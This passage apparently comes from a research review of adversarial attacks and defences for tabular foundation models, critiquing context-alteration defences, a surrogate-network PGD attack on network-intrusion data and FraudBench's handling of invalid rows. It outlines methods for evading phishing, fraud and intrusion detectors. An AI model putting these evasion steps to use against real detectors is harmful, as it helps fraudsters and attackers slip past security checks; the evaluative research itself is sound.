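4. Do the same for the remaining parts, then divide the rows again and repeat, for up to 20 passes.

If the model works like a vote among nearby context rows, this could help because a phishing address altered to look harmless now lands near rows that were altered in the same way but labeled "phishing". Those labels count toward classifying the address as phishing.

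Each cell in the next table gives accuracy in percent under CAPGD and then under CAA. The budget is 0.5 again. HELOC, an extra data set, contains homeowners' credit histories.

| Data set | Model | No defence | Context altered by CAPGD | Context altered by CAA | Fine-tuning with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 47.6 / 25.2 | 94.7 / 25.9 | 96.1 / 69.4 | 51.1 / 31.2 |
| URL | TabICL | 82.9 / 20.2 | 95.8 / 31.0 | 97.0 / 75.6 | 80.3 / 22.6 |
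| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 22.4 / 9.0 | 42.0 / 14.7 | 49.3 / 41.2 | 20.6 / 12.0 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 18.5 / 10.2 | 47.1 / 20.8 | 51.2 / 39.6 | 22.6 / 20.4 |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 49.2 / 30.8 | 63.7 / 42.5 | 65.7 / 51.5 | 38.2 / 31.1 |
| WiDS | TabICL | 38.2 / 30.5 | 55.5 / 50.3 | 60.0 / 54.7 | 44.1 / 32.2 |
| HELOC | TabPFNv2 | 5.0 / 0.3 | 67.9 / 7.4 | 73.0 / 35.4 | 0.3 / 0.1 |
| HELOC | TabICL | 11.9 / 10.9 | 66.5 / 10.8 | 72.4 / 40.8 | 17.3 / 7.2 |

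Altering the context with CAA raises robust accuracy under CAA by at least 20 points in every row. On the phishing data, the published accuracy and recall imply that false alarms rise only from about 4% to 6% of harmless addresses, so the gain does not come from flagging everything.

Two of the adversarially trained ordinary networks, TabTransformer and RLN, still do better than the foundation models on the loan data, with robust accuracies above 60%. On HELOC, the foundation models do better than every ordinary network except TabNet, which predicts the same class for every applicant.

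The defence also reduces the convenience of using a model that needs no training. Even with the less compute-intensive CAPGD, altering TabPFNv2's context took about two hours each for the phishing and loan data, and more than five for the hospital data.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

The evaluation assumes an attacker with full access to the weights and context, but it uses only CAPGD and CAA with their usual settings, and neither attack was designed to get around this defence.

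The phishing results suggest that the defence works partly by gradient masking. With a context altered by CAPGD, TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAPGD nearly doubles to 94.7%, but its accuracy under CAA rises by less than one percentage point.

With a context altered by CAA, CAPGD takes only 0.1 points off TabPFNv2's clean accuracy of 96.2%. Almost all of CAA's remaining success must therefore come from MOEVA's 100 generations. Running more generations greatly reduced the undefended models' accuracy on this data, so a longer search could also lower the 69.4% considerably. An attacker could also compute gradients through the original context, or through RLN, and try the resulting rows on the defended model. The study reports none of these tests.

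In the researchers' transfer tests, rows made to attack RLN fooled the undefended TabICL more often than a direct attack on TabICL did. This casts doubt on their expectation that the defence will work better against attackers with less access.

They also prove that the altered context converges under five assumptions. One is that, on average, each replacement lowers the model's loss under attack, which comes close to assuming that the defence works. Even if all five hold, the proof does not rule out other successful attacks.

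*RAD-TFM* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2026) trains "robust" foundation models on synthetic data sets chosen to be difficult. The method aims to improve accuracy on ordinary data, not resistance to altered rows, although its name could suggest a defence against attacks.

### PGD through an imitation network

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler gradient attack and also covers poisoned contexts. It shares no authors or datasets with the CAPGD papers. Its data come from CIC-IDS2017, with 75 features of network traffic, and N-BaIoT, with 114 features of traffic from connected devices. The target models were TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost, each with 2,000 labelled rows.

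The attack does not need the victim's gradients:

1. Train a small network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, to reproduce the victim's predicted probabilities.
2. Run 50 steps of PGD with momentum on this imitation. The first step is a quarter of the budget, and the step halves every ten rounds.
3. Try the altered rows on the victim.

The budget ε limits how much each feature can change, measured in standard deviations. The evasion rate is the share of correctly classified rows whose prediction changes. As a control, the researchers added random noise, drawn for each feature from the range −ε to ε.

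On CIC-IDS2017, the attack's evasion rate exceeded that of random noise by up to 38 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and 39 for XGBoost. On N-BaIoT, the largest differences were 54 and 52 points, respectively. TabICL was less consistent. On CIC-IDS2017, its difference was 35 points at ε = 0.05 but less than one point at ε = 0.5, where a high evasion rate alone would have greatly overstated the attack's advantage over noise.

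The comparison with uniform noise favours the attack, however, because PGD tends to push features to the perturbation limit, ε, while the noise moves them half as far on average. A row with every feature at the limit has moved about 1.7 times as far in L2 distance as a typical noisy row. Noise that moves each feature by exactly +ε or −ε would separate the effect of the perturbation's direction from the effect of its size.

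The control for how well the small network imitates its victim is also weak. The two agreed on 98% to 99% of clean rows, but the victims are more than 99% accurate on these data sets, so any good classifier would agree with them about as often. Agreement on altered rows would be more informative.

Nassiri and colleagues say their attack is not a faithful implementation of CAPGD, because it omits constraint repair. It also shrinks its step size on a fixed schedule instead of adjusting it to the attack's progress, and it treats every feature as mutable. Some successful rows may therefore describe traffic that cannot exist.

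The results show that small, well-chosen changes can flip the predictions of both foundation models and XGBoost, and that an attacker needs only the predicted probabilities to find these changes. They don't establish how often valid traffic would evade detection, because enforcing the constraints would lower the evasion rate and a stronger attack on the target model itself could raise it.

### FraudBench and the counting of invalid rows

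Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, come closer to an independent test of constraint handling. They share no authors with the CAPGD papers, publish their own code and prepared the Lending Club data themselves, with 188 columns instead of 47. They attacked a small neural network for ten rounds with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and handled the constraints in four ways:

- ignore them;
- ignore them during the attack and filter out invalid rows afterwards;
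- repair the row after every step, by recomputing the instalment or restoring one-hot categories;
- repair the row and also block changes to features outside the attacker's control.

They call the version that ignores constraints "unmodified CAPGD", but published CAPGD includes penalties and repair. Their third version is closer to the original.

For each attack, the table gives the PR-AUC and the average number of valid rows whose prediction changed in either direction. PR-AUC measures how well the model ranks fraud or default cases above normal ones. A random ranking scores about the share of fraud or default cases in the data.

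| Data set | Share of fraud or default | Clean PR-AUC | Constraints ignored | Repair | Repair and blocked features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 20% | 0.308 | 0.105 / 3.7 | 0.105 / 2,071.0 | 0.105 / 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 / 0.0 | 0.079 / 93.7 | 0.412 / 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 / 0.0 | 0.440 / 17.0 | 0.501 / 13.0 |

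Filtering the loan examples after the attack would leave about four successes, while repairing them during the attack produces more than 2,000 with the same network and budget. PR-AUC does not show this difference because all three attacks reduce it to about 0.11, the lowest possible value when 20% of loans default.

Blocking features made the loan attack seem stronger without helping it fool the network more often. By the filtered success rate, 73.2% of the changed predictions with repair alone came from valid rows. This implies about 2,829 changes in total, almost the same number as with blocked features. Blocking probably kept the attack from altering features such as account counts and breaking the rules that link them.

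On the IEEE-CIS payment data, the same restriction cut successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. The attacker apparently controls few of the features that matter to the model, which would be real protection.

The counts for both payment data sets are also low because the attack cannot change a category. With a budget of 0.1, one-hot entries cannot move far enough for the repair to produce a new category, although a real fraudster might easily choose a different type of purchase.

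Class imbalance makes some of the results very noisy. In a fourth data set of card payments, only 0.17% are fraudulent. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that, so the test set contained about ten frauds. The attack lowered PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598, but the standard deviation across three runs was 0.189 before the attack and 0.262 after it.

### How filtering changes the ranking of models

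FraudBench also compares the neural network with XGBoost and an ensemble, using Square Attack, a random search method. On the IEEE-CIS payments, changing how invalid rows are treated reverses the models' ranking.

| Model | PR-AUC, invalid rows included | PR-AUC, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |

Neither column shows which models best resist valid attacks, because the first includes impossible payments among the successful attacks and the second mostly reflects how well each model performed before the attack. The neural network, for example, scored 0.432 in the second column and 0.433 on clean data.

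Zeng and colleagues write that filtering discards invalid rows. But when CAPGD produced no valid rows on this data, the filtered score was still 0.433, so their code probably replaces invalid rows with the originals, as TabularBench does.

Adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC on the loans from 0.105 to 0.316 under attack with repair and blocked features, slightly above the undefended network's clean score. The same kind of attack generated both the training and test examples, and Zeng and colleagues leave a comparison with CAA and MOEVA to future work. The network may have become robust, or it may have learned to block the gradients CAPGD uses, as TabPFNv2 seems to do when CAPGD has altered its context.
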